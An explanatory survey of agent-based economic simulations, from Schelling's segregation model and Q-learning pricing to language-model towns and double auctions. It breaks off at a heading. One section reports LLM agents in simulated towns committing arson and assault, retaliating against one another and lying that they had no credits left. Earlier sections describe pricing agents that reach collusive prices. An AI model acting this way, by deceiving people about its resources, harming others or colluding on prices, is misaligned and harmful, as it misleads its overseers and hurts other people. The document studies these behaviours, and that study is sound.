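# Simulated markets and societies of software agents, from rule-following programs to language models

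## What these simulations are and what they are for

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which researchers specify individual agents and how they can interact, then run them together to see what happens to the group. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions by its own rule, learning procedure or model. Social scientists have built such models since the 1970s to study housing, stock markets, auctions, pricing and cooperation. For most of that time the agents were short programs, often a few lines of arithmetic. Since about 2023 many researchers have instead used language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT that takes a written prompt and returns a written reply.

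A programmer can know every line of every agent's code and still be unable to predict what a market of them will do, because each agent's best move depends on the moves of the others, which are also adjusting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that learn as they go in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They judged a mathematical analysis infeasible, so they ran the programs and observed how they behaved.

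### The parts of a simulation

The builder of a simulation must decide who the agents are, what rules they act under, what each can see, what each stands to gain, how long the simulation runs and what to measure. Two simulations with language-model agents show how widely these choices can vary. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates a market with two sellers. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town with 100 agents and 762 businesses on the street map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal.

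In the two-seller market, only the sellers are agents, and a formula represents the customers. In the town, the customers are agents too. The same agents earn wages, buy food and in some cases own the shops.

The rules of interaction (who may do what, when, and what happens next) are called the institution. In the market, both sellers post their prices at the same moment, and customers can only accept or refuse them. In the town, an agent picks from a list of 19 actions, such as starting a shift, changing a price or inviting someone to talk, and the agents wake and act at different moments within each simulated hour. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his laboratory markets, treats the institution in his prize lecture as having its own workings, separate from the traders' minds. In 1982 he had insisted, in a line quoted in The Decision Lab's *Vernon Smith*, that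 nobody can design such an experiment without designing an institution in full detail. The same is true of software, where any rule the builder leaves vague is still fixed by how the code is written.

Information is what each agent can observe. A townsperson perceives only what lies within 80 metres. A seller in the market sees both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. Nothing in its instructions indicates that the competitor is a program. Payoffs are what the agents gain or lose. A seller's payoff is its profit, which is the margin on each unit times the number of units sold. The town has no such score, though a ledger tracks every rupee.

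The number of times the agents' interactions repeat is easy to overlook and can decide the result. The market runs for 300 rounds. In the town, the correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and after two simulated weeks was 0.964, which looks like a society where hardly anyone changes rank. After 26 weeks the correlation had fallen to 0.752, though that figure comes from a single run. The measured outcome normally describes the group over a stretch of time, such as the average price in the last 50 rounds or the inequality of wealth.

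### One round of a pricing market

Fish and colleagues print the record of one opening round, which is enough to understand the whole mechanism. Each unit costs the seller $1 to make.

1. Each agent picks a price without seeing what the other is about to pick. One chose $1.50, having written in its notes that a low price would attract customers and produce data. (The note calls this a "loss leader", although the seller makes 50 cents on every unit.) The other chose $2.76.
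2. The simulation turns the two prices into sales. Each product gets a weight, the number *e* raised to the power (2 − price)/0.25, and the option of buying nothing gets a weight of 1. A price of $1.50 gives a weight of 7.389, and $2.76 gives 0.048. Out of 100 possible sales, the cheaper seller therefore gets 100 × 7.389/(7.389 + 0.048 + 1), or 87.58.
3. Profit follows: 87.58 units at 50 cents each is $43.79. The same formula leaves the dearer seller with about 0.57 units and a profit of roughly $1.
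4. The simulation adds the round to each seller's history, and the next round begins.

The 0.25 in the formula sets how readily customers switch sellers. With a smaller number, almost everyone would buy from the cheaper seller even if the prices differed by only a few cents.

### Nash equilibrium and the repeated game

Now suppose the two sellers, A and B, can charge only $1.50 or $1.90. The formula gives these profits per round, with A's profit first in each cell.

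| | B charges $1.50 | B charges $1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1.50** | 23.4, 23.4 | 37.4, 13.6 |
| **A charges $1.90** | 13.6, 37.4 | 33.7, 33.7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both sellers charge $1.90, either one can cut to $1.50 and earn 37.4 instead of 33.7, so this is not an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium if one charges $1.50 and the other $1.90, because the higher-priced seller can match the cut and earn 23.4 instead of 13.6. If both charge $1.50, a seller that raised its price alone would fall from 23.4 to 13.6, so this is the equilibrium, even though both would earn more if both charged $1.90. A game with this structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result is similar when sellers can choose any price. The equilibrium is then about $1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers'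 joint profit is about $1.92.

A market can be in equilibrium without fixed prices. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes a market, modelled at IBM, in which no set of fixed prices is stable. In equilibrium, each seller draws its price at random from a particular distribution.

Repetition changes what there is to choose. A seller in a repeated game chooses a plan, which gives a price for every history that might arise. Take this plan: charge $1.90 as long as the other seller has always done so, and after any cut charge $1.50 for good. If both sellers follow it, each earns 33.7 a round. A seller that cuts earns 37.4 once and then 23.4 in every later round, so it gains 3.7 now and loses 10.3 a round from then on. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives next round. Holding to $1.90 is at least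 as good when

33.7 ≥ (1 − δ) × 37.4 + δ × 23.4,

that is, when δ is at least about 0.26. With more prices to choose from, a seller can pick a more profitable cut, and Calvano and colleagues put the threshold in their version of this market at about 0.4.

So two sellers who both follow this plan are in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even though $1.90 is not an equilibrium of any single round. Charging $1.50 forever is also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Theory doesn't settle which one a given pair of agents will reach, which is a large part of why researchers run simulations. The argument also requires that the sellers not know which round is last. If both know that round 300 is the last, neither can be punished for cutting its price in that round, so both cut. Since they will cut in round 300 whatever happens in round 299, they also cut in round 299, and the same reasoning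 applies to every earlier round. The prompt that Fish and colleagues wrote mentions no last round.

### How each kind of agent picks its next price

The simplest agents follow a rule that stays the same whatever happens. One of the rules that Kephart and colleagues tested, the derivative follower, needs no knowledge of customers or competitors. It changes its price by a small step, checks its profit, and keeps moving the price in the same direction until profit falls, then reverses. Another, which they call "myoptimal" (for myopically optimal), uses the competitors' current prices and a full description of the buyers to compute the price that will earn the most until another seller changes its price. Such rules were already in commercial use. The online bookseller Books.com used a program to look up the prices of three large rivals and go slightly below the lowest. When sellers all undercut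 one another in this way, they can start price wars.

A learning procedure starts without information about which prices are good and finds a good one by trial and error. Most of the pricing research uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might be in and a column for each price it might charge. In the main set-up of Calvano and colleagues, there are 15 possible prices and a situation is the pair of prices from the round before, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry is a running estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. Usually the program charges the price with the highest entry in its current row, but sometimes it charges a random price to gather information. It does this constantly at first and hardly ever later on. After each round, it moves the entry it just used part of the way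 towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new row. Learning is slow because the program corrects only one entry per round. With middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour stopped changing.

A language-model agent chooses its action by responding to a written prompt rather than consulting a table of values. In the market of Fish and colleagues, the software writes a new prompt for each seller in every round. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the results of up to 100 past rounds. It also contains two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous round. The model fills in a template with its observations, new contents for both files and a price, which the software extracts. If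 the reply does not fit the template, the software sends the prompt again, up to ten times. Because the model's reply is partly random, the same prompt can produce different prices.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes the model in such systems as a fixed asset, whose weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same however long the simulation runs. The agent can learn only through the text in its prompt, which is why the notes matter. In a test with a single seller, all 12 runs with both files settled on the most profitable price. When the software wiped the files after every round but left the table of past results in place, only 6 of 12 runs did so.

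Each of these agents uses profit differently. The derivative follower reverses the direction of its price changes when profit falls, and the Q-learner uses profit to update its table. The language model's prompt contains a column of profit figures and a sentence asking for more profit, and only experiments can show how much the figures affect its reply. The language model also has ideas about pricing from its training text, as the remark about loss leaders shows, whereas the Q-learner's first thousand prices are almost random.

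### Simulating people, or studying the software

Researchers put language models into markets for two purposes, and a result that is good evidence for one can be worthless for the other.

One purpose of these simulations is to learn about people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose treating a language model as *Homo silicus*, a rough computational model of a person that an economist can give preferences and place in a scenario. They used a survey question from 1986, in which about 82 per cent of respondents said it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They put the question to GPT-4 under a range of political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the size of the increase. The left-leaning personas always judged the original increase unfair, and larger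 increases were generally judged more harshly. Horton and colleagues state that their aim is to understand humans, that studying the models themselves is a separate line of research, and that results of this kind still need to be confirmed with actual people.

The other purpose is to learn about the software itself, because it is going to do the trading. Kephart and colleagues had this aim in 2000, when they expected billions of programs to buy and sell on the internet. They called these programs "a new species of economic agent" and warned that it would be dangerous to assume that theories drawn from centuries of human trade would fit them. Fish and colleagues contrast their work with Horton's and likewise treat language-model agents as a new kind of economic actor that needs its own behavioural study. They can also point to deployments, including pricing tools at Delta, Virgin Atlantic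 and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

The simulated town in Pokhara shows why a simulation's purpose matters. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random. After 311 simulated hours, the recipients still held 96.7 per cent of the money, whereas human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall. The town therefore fails on this point as a simulation of the people of Lakeside, and nobody should use it to predict what a cash grant would do there. The result is still useful as evidence of what such agents do with money they control, but that evidence is narrow, because replacing the underlying model with another one changed every outcome the researchers measured.

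Horton and colleagues raise a worry about their own method that also depends on what the simulation is for. A language model has probably been trained on papers about the famous economics experiments, so it may be repeating their results when it seems to be behaving like a person. That contaminates a study of people, but it is much less of a problem for a study of how a pricing agent will behave, because the model that a firm installs will have been trained on the same papers.

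### From Schelling to language models

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of residential segregation in which markers on a board represent households and move according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both used simple rules to study how people behave. Economists went on to build whole markets out of rule-following programs, in a field called agent-based computational economics. *Diagon* (2026), which describes a test market for AI labour, cites surveys of this field by Leigh Tesfatsion and Blake LeBaron. In the 1990s computer scientists began to design agents that would trade on people's behalf. Kasbah, a marketplace from the MIT Media Lab, let people delegate haggling to programs. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and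 Kephart, 1999) modelled programs that compare prices and programs that set them, and *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics*, from the same circle of researchers, compared Q-learning with three fixed rules.

In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak put Q-learners into a market where firms choose quantities, and the pricing study by Calvano and colleagues followed in 2020. Horton circulated the first draft on *Homo silicus* in 2023, using the now obsolete GPT-3. That same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues presented *Generative Agents*, a small simulated town whose inhabitants ran on a language model with a memory. Fish and colleagues released the first version of their study in January 2024, and by 2026 the town of Regmi and colleagues could run for half a simulated year. Researchers from the older tradition have mixed feelings about this work. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and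 colleagues (2025) warn that the builders of language-model agents risk spending their effort on problems that earlier work on multi-agent systems already addressed. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, a keynote at the field's main conference, Michael Wooldridge (2026) asked what three decades of that work can teach about the new agents.

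## Emergent behaviour: patterns nobody programmed

An emergent pattern is a regularity in a group that arises from the agents' interaction and does not appear in any agent's rules or instructions. For example, no driver intends to create a traffic jam on an open road, and a driver alone on that road never encounters one. Researchers can test each part of this definition separately. They can rerun the simulation with different random numbers to see whether the pattern recurs, read the agents' rules or instructions to see whether someone wrote it in, and run one agent alone, or cut the agents off from one another, to see whether the pattern needs interaction.

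Among behaviours that only look emergent, those the designer wrote in are the easiest to identify. The Books.com program priced slightly below its cheapest rival because a programmer wrote that rule, so the undercutting was not emergent, although a price war among several such programs would be. With language-model agents, the designer can specify behaviour in ordinary English through the prompt. If the prompt describes voting as a duty, widespread voting in the simulated town is not evidence of emergence. Researchers can test whether that sentence caused the voting by deleting it and running the simulation again.

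Behaviour that a language model reproduces from its training text is much harder to rule out. The training text includes accounts of elections, feuds and bank runs, so ten copies of the model can act out the same familiar story without influencing one another. Inspecting the prompt will not reveal whether this has happened. Researchers can test for it by asking a single agent to predict how the story goes, or by setting a task whose outcome no text could supply, such as agreeing on an arbitrary name.

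### Schelling's model of segregation

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) examines how neighbourhoods can become segregated through individual choices alone. According to Hayes (2013), Schelling worked out his first version with pencil and paper, using plus signs and zeros along a line. An even smaller version is enough to show the mechanism.

Put twelve households on a ring, six pluses and six zeros. Each household looks at its four nearest neighbours, two on either side, and is content if at least two of the four are of its own sort. Two discontented households of different sorts may trade places if the trade will leave both content. (Schelling's households moved to a new spot instead of trading, but trading is easier to follow by hand.)

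| What happens | The ring (position 12 is next to position 1) | Discontented positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect mixture | `+ 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0` | none |
| 6 and 7 change places by chance | `+ 0 + 0 + + 0 0 + 0 + 0` | 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| 4 and 9 trade | `+ 0 + + + + 0 0 0 0 + 0` | 2, 11 |
| 2 and 11 trade | `+ + + + + + 0 0 0 0 0 0` | none |

In the first row, every household has exactly two neighbours of its own kind, so all are content with the perfect mixture. Then one accidental change leaves four households discontented. The zero at position 4, for instance, now has three pluses among its four neighbours. It trades places with the plus at position 9, which makes both content but leaves the households at positions 2 and 11 with only one neighbour of their own kind each. After those two trade places as well, the zeros and pluses are completely separated.

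Four trades are possible after the accident. If households 6 and 7 trade back, the mixture returns. Any of the other three leads to complete separation. On average, 75 per cent of a household's neighbours are then like itself, although no household asked for more than 50 per cent and all were content with the 50 per cent they had at the start.

This fits the definition because no household follows a rule about separation, or even about being in the majority. Each trade helps the two households that make it but changes the surroundings of others, which then move in turn. The usual computer version puts red and blue agents on a grid. In Runestone Academy's *Schelling’s Model*, about a tenth of the cells are empty, and an agent is happy if at least two of the eight surrounding cells hold agents of its own colour. In the version that comes with the teaching software NetLogo, agents that want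 30 per cent of their neighbours to be similar typically end up with around 70 per cent.

### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built an artificial society on this principle and described it in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). The society lives on Sugarscape, a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges connect. Sugar is the only good. Each cell holds up to four units, and the richest cells form two hills. Eaten sugar grows back at one unit a round.

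Every agent has two fixed traits, drawn at random. Its vision, from one to six, is the number of cells it can see in each of the four compass directions. Its metabolism, from one to four, is the number of units of sugar it burns each round. On its turn, an agent moves to the free cell in view with the most sugar, choosing the nearest if several tie. It adds all the sugar there to its store, then burns what its metabolism requires. It dies if its store runs out.

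To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell also gave the agents a natural lifespan of 60 to 100 rounds and replaced each dead agent with a newborn that had random traits and a small random endowment. The agents' holdings were fairly equal at first, but before long most held little and a few held a great deal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, rose from about 0.23 to about 0.50.

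The inequality is often given as a textbook case of emergence because no rule refers to it, but it is a less clear case than Schelling's. Some inequality would appear even if every agent had a private copy of the landscape, because an agent that burns one unit a round saves faster than one that burns four, and an old agent has had longer to save than a young one. Only the part that comes from competition for the same cells is emergent in the strict sense, and separating it out would require a run in which agents cannot interfere with one another.

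### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Epstein and Axtell hoped that social scientists would come to interpret the question "can you explain it?" as "can you grow it?" They meant that an explanation of a social pattern should name rules for individuals and show that those rules produce the pattern. Epstein later clarified that growing a pattern is necessary to explain how it arises, but not sufficient.

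That qualification is needed because very different rules can produce the same pattern. In one simple game, everyone in a large crowd starts with $100. Two people chosen at random toss a coin, and the loser gives the winner a dollar if he has one. *Statistical Mechanics of Money* (2000), by the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, implies that after enough rounds the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.5. That is almost exactly the Sugarscape figure, although the coin-toss game has no hills, eyesight, metabolism or death. Someone who saw only the distribution of wealth could not tell which of the two societies had produced it.

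Schelling knew that his model had the same limitation. His 1971 paper opens by listing other sources of segregation, including the practices of organisations and sorting by some other trait correlated with group membership. He wrote in the abstract of *Models of Segregation* (1969) that the models help to clarify how far anyone can infer individual preferences from a segregated outcome. Households on the ring separated completely even though they were happy with an even mixture, so the outcome reveals little about their preferences.

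*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) rightly concludes that preferences alone *could* segregate a city, which does not mean that they segregated any actual one. In *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook page, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful but says that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America came about. To show that preferences did segregate a particular city, a researcher needs evidence about the pattern and about individuals, such as what they want, how they move and who prevents them from moving.

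### Language-model towns: Smallville and AgentSociety

Language-model agents add a difficulty because nobody can read the rule they follow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) puts such agents into Schelling's grid, a good controlled setting because the rest of the model is well understood. But many textbooks describe the grid, so the agents may be reproducing patterns from their training text.

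In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant began with a paragraph of biography and kept a running record of what it saw and did. Before each decision, the software retrieved the most recent, important and relevant memories from this record and put them into the prompt. From time to time, it had the model draw general conclusions from an inhabitant's memories and stored those too.

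The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. One agent, a café owner named Isabella, spread the word, and after two simulated days 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party. Five of the 12 she had invited turned up at the right time. The party itself was not emergent, because Park and colleagues had written the plan for it into Isabella's biography. The spread of the news is a better candidate, since agents also heard about the party from one another and arranged to go together. But Park and colleagues report only one run of one town, and it would take more runs to show whether news regularly spreads that way.

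*AgentSociety* (Piao et al., 2025) took the idea to a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 agents that had needs, emotions, jobs and daily journeys. In an experiment on opinions about gun control, about half the agents became more extreme when they talked only with others who shared their view, compared with 39 per cent when nobody restricted who talked to whom. When they talked only with opponents, about nine in ten became more moderate. These shifts depended on interaction, and nobody instructed the agents to polarise. But the agents may only have been repeating a pattern from their language models' training text, which often discusses echo chambers. A useful check would be to show a single agent the same messages, outside any society, and see whether its opinion moves by the same amount.

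In another of their experiments, a hurricane approached the simulated city and the ten thousand agents travelled much less, as real residents do. The fall in total traffic is a realistic group pattern, but it is not emergent, because each agent could have stayed at home for its own reasons even if it had been the only inhabitant.

### Emergence AI's five towns

The most widely reported society of this kind comes from Emergence AI, a company in New York. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, meant to run for 15 days. The towns had the same map, roles, rules and starting resources, and each agent could use more than 120 tools, from voting to setting fire to a building. Only the underlying models differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The models were mostly the cheaper versions then available, and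 newer ones have since overtaken them.

The survival figures below are from the paper, and the crime counts are from the company's own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
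| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. It reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but its counts for individual agents add up to 237. It also lists 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, in one part of the paper and 56 in another. These discrepancies don't change the contrast between zero crimes and several hundred.

#### How often each town ran

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and that the broad outcome was the same each time. They report one representative run per town and released only those runs' logs, so outsiders can inspect just one run of each. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who rebuilt the town from the published material, say instead in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that the company ran one world per model.

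Hyland-Wood and his co-authors carried out 79 main runs of the rebuilt town, all with a newer Grok model because the original is no longer available. In one set of five runs with the same rules, characters and model, the agents committed 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. A single run could therefore have made the town look either peaceful or violent. The runs are evidence of how much such towns vary, but they cannot independently confirm that Grok is violent, because the team adjusted the rewards for crime until their ordinary town produced at least ten crimes a day.

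Even with only one published run per model, a gap as wide as 0 to 683 probably reflects differences between the models, especially if the unpublished runs gave similar results. One comparison also holds the role fixed. The "risk researcher" broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions in the Grok town, but in only 0.07 per cent when Claude played it in the mixed town, though the other agents were different too. We can't tell from the published figures how much of any gap is due to chance, and Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking the models.

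#### What the agents were told

The September 2026 Live Science news report *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* gives the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit the logs of the Grok town well, since fighting began there within hours and five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

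The prompts suggest a simpler cause. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed ways to restore it. One was to write good blog posts, and another was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", such as punching and intimidation. It also included a reminder that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

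The company's report lists a "conflict mediator" among the ten roles, but the agent in that role, named Anchor, was given the text "You manufacture productive conflict", and its suggested means included "physical confrontations". In two of the studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor committed 90 and 86 per cent of all crimes. Removing the effects of Influence made no clear difference to the amount of crime, which suggests that the role text led to the crimes rather than the reward.

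The prompt can't be the whole cause, since ten Claude agents received the same prompt and committed no crimes. Agents running on the same model also differed. In the mixed town, the Gemini agent Anchor committed only 3 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, while two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216. The model affected which agents became violent, but violence that the instructions invite is not emergent, even when only some models produce it.

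#### Which of the towns' patterns pass

The peaceful town has the same problem as the violent ones. On the first day the Claude agents passed a dozen measures, including an "Inaction Tax" proposed by Flora, whose role text told it to push for taxes and said that the economy "should punish inaction". Every agent also started with a constitution that made voting compulsory. The near-unanimity is more interesting, because the agents voted in favour 98 per cent of the time although the prompt warned them not to approve everything. But if each Claude agent is simply agreeable, ten of them will agree without influencing one another, and Akkil and colleagues report no test that would distinguish agreeableness from influence.

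The collapse of the Grok town may have been a series of individual failures rather than a collective event. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the logs suggest that the agents died because they ran out of energy, not because others attacked them, and some still had enough credits to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents also failed to keep themselves alive, even though there was hardly any crime around them. Agents that neglect their own survival in a group may well do the same alone. Putting one agent in an empty town would be a simple way to settle the question.

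Lying about money comes closer to counting as emergent behaviour. Agents in four of the five towns announced that they had no credits and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that they had some. Claude agents did this most, with 18 confirmed cases, though one lie sent to five neighbours counts as five. Nobody instructed the agents to lie, and agents running on more than one model did it. But nobody has shown that the group matters, for instance that agents began lying after seeing it work for others.

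The strongest evidence that interaction changes agents' behaviour comes from the mixed town. Kade, the risk researcher, ran on Claude with the same role text in both the Claude town and the mixed one. Among other Claude agents, it committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In its report, the company concludes from such cases that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, and it is also a very common plot in Claude's training text. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, in one published run. They show that an agent's surroundings can change what it does, but they are too few to establish a regular pattern.

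Akkil and colleagues find a larger effect in the same direction for Grok, whose agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in an all-Grok town and 0.4 per cent in a mixed town. They suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town. But Grok filled all ten roles in the first town, including Anchor, and only three in the second, so the comparison changes the roles as well as the neighbours.

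A second season of the experiment began on 29 June 2026 and added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told Journal du Net that the characters and their roles had stayed the same (*Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)*, 2026). More models will give a better picture of how models differ. To learn which patterns the agents produce without being asked, the company would also need to rewrite the roles and publish every run.

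## Market efficiency: does the trader matter, or only the rules?

Allocative efficiency is the total gain a group of traders makes from trading with one another, as a share of the largest gain they could have made. (In finance, "market efficiency" often refers instead to how fully prices reflect the available information.) Allocative efficiency is high when the goods go to the buyers who value them most, from the sellers who can supply them at the lowest cost.

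A small market might have three buyers, who each want one unit, and three sellers, who each have one to sell. The buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $5, and the sellers have costs of $3, $6 and $9. These values and costs are the traders' reservation prices, the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. If the $10 buyer trades with the $3 seller, they gain $7 between them. The price determines how they split the $7 but doesn't change the total.

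The most this group can gain is $9, which happens when the $10 and $8 buyers trade with the $3 and $6 sellers. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $6 seller, and the $5 buyer with the $3 seller, the gains are $4 and $2, so efficiency is 6/9, or 67 per cent. The $8 buyer and the $9 seller are left over and cannot make a deal. Having the $5 buyer trade in place of the $8 buyer costs the group $3. More trades can reduce the gain further. If the $10, $8 and $5 buyers trade with the $9, $6 and $3 sellers respectively, everybody gets a deal, but the total gain is only $5.

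At any price between $6 and $8, exactly two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Any such price is a competitive equilibrium, and trading at it yields the full $9. But each trader knows only one of the six figures, so none can work out an equilibrium price.

### Smith's experiments with people

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle in pairs. Prices were volatile and the traders realised only a fraction of the possible gains, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Vernon Smith kept the private reservation prices (the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept) but changed the trading rules to a continuous double auction. Any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an ask at any time, everyone can see the quotes, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet.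 The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is called the spread, and accepting the other side's price is called crossing the spread. Most of the world's large financial exchanges use some version of these rules.

Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government by De Luca, Szostek, Cartlidge and Cliff, describes Smith's method. His subjects, mostly students, each had one unit to buy or sell. Their reward depended on the difference between their reservation price and the price at which they traded, and those who didn't trade got nothing. Each trading "day" lasted five to ten minutes, and then Smith handed out new units and started another.

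In the first market Smith reported in 1962, the competitive equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints his figures. The average price was $1.80 on the first day and $2.03 on the fifth. Smith also measured the scatter of prices with a coefficient α, the root-mean-square distance of the day's prices from the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. Two trades at $1.80 and $2.20, for example, would give an α of 10. In Smith's market, α fell from 11.8 to 3.5 over the five days. According to the Foresight review, people in experiments of this kind typically come very close to 100 per cent efficiency after a day or two.

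### Zero-intelligence traders

Smith's subjects were inexperienced, but they were people trying to make money. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much that mattered by replacing the people with programs that post random prices.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's experiment. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, traded under five different patterns of supply and demand. The traders were graduate business students in some sessions, with four minutes to trade, and programs in others, with 30 seconds. The software picked a program at random, and that program drew a random whole number between 1 and 200 as its bid or ask. The programs had no memory and did not respond to the market. Gode and Sunder called them zero-intelligence traders and built two versions. Unconstrained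 traders could post any price, even one that would lose them money. Constrained buyers could not bid above their value for the good, and constrained sellers could not ask less than their cost.

The human markets and the constrained random markets both reached efficiencies close to 99 per cent. The markets with unconstrained traders reached about 90 per cent at best.

The three-buyer market shows why the constraint makes such a difference. Given enough time, unconstrained traders continue until everyone has traded. The buyers' values add up to $23 and the sellers' costs to $18, so the group gains $5 no matter who trades with whom, and efficiency is 56 per cent. Constrained traders never make a losing trade, and their random draws also tend to let the buyers with the most to gain trade first. If the lowest ask is $4, the $10 buyer, who draws evenly between $0 and $10, has a 60 per cent chance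 of bidding enough to trade on a given turn. The chance is 50 per cent for the $8 buyer and only 20 per cent for the $5 buyer.

Gode and Sunder's argument has two premises, that random traders achieve nearly full efficiency and that they have no skill. If both are true, skill is unnecessary and the efficiency must come from the rules of the auction. They wrote in their abstract that the auction's efficiency "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

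*Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) extended the result to an economy where traders swap two goods. The random traders accepted only swaps that left them better off. Apart from small rounding effects, every simulation ended at a point where no further swap could help both sides. That point was usually near the competitive equilibrium but not on it, so traders can exhaust the gains from trade without reaching the equilibrium.

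### Random traders do not find the price

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their constrained markets converged towards equilibrium, but this claim has held up badly. Gjerstad and Shachat compared typical trading periods and found that the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. Prices among random traders do narrow somewhat during a trading period, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and leave. When everyone returns for the next period, prices vary as widely as before, because random traders, unlike people, don't remember earlier prices.

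A little learning is enough to close this gap. Gjerstad and John Dickhaut designed a program that estimates from recent quotes how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose a buyer values a unit at $10. A bid of $6 with a 50 per cent chance of success has an expected gain of $2.00, and a bid of $7 with an 80 per cent chance has one of $2.40, so the program bids $7. With a later version of this program, the standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as with people. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) found a similar difference in a market of ten buyers and ten sellers. Constrained random traders had an α of 15.6 and Gjerstad–Dickhaut traders 4.2. Efficiency differed much less, at 95.7 and 99.2 per cent.

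In the late 1990s, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that even the *average* price among random traders comes out right only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes. Suppose ten buyers each value a unit at $100 and fifteen sellers can each supply one for $50. Five sellers will be unable to sell, so competition among sellers should push the price down to $50. But constrained random buyers bid anything up to $100, and the sellers ask anything from $50 upwards. Trades therefore occur across the range from $50 to $100, and the average price is well above $50. When the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images, the errors on the two sides cancel, and the average lands near equilibrium without any competitive pressure. Cliff showed that Gode and Sunder had used curves for which a short calculation predicts the average price.

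The Foresight review, which Cliff co-wrote, adds that random traders would also score badly on efficiency in the less convenient markets. That does not follow in the example above, where any buyer and seller who trade gain $50 between them, so ten trades produce full efficiency whatever the prices. Cliff and Bruten's objection refutes the claim about prices, but the claim about efficiency needs a different test.

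### What the budget constraint contains

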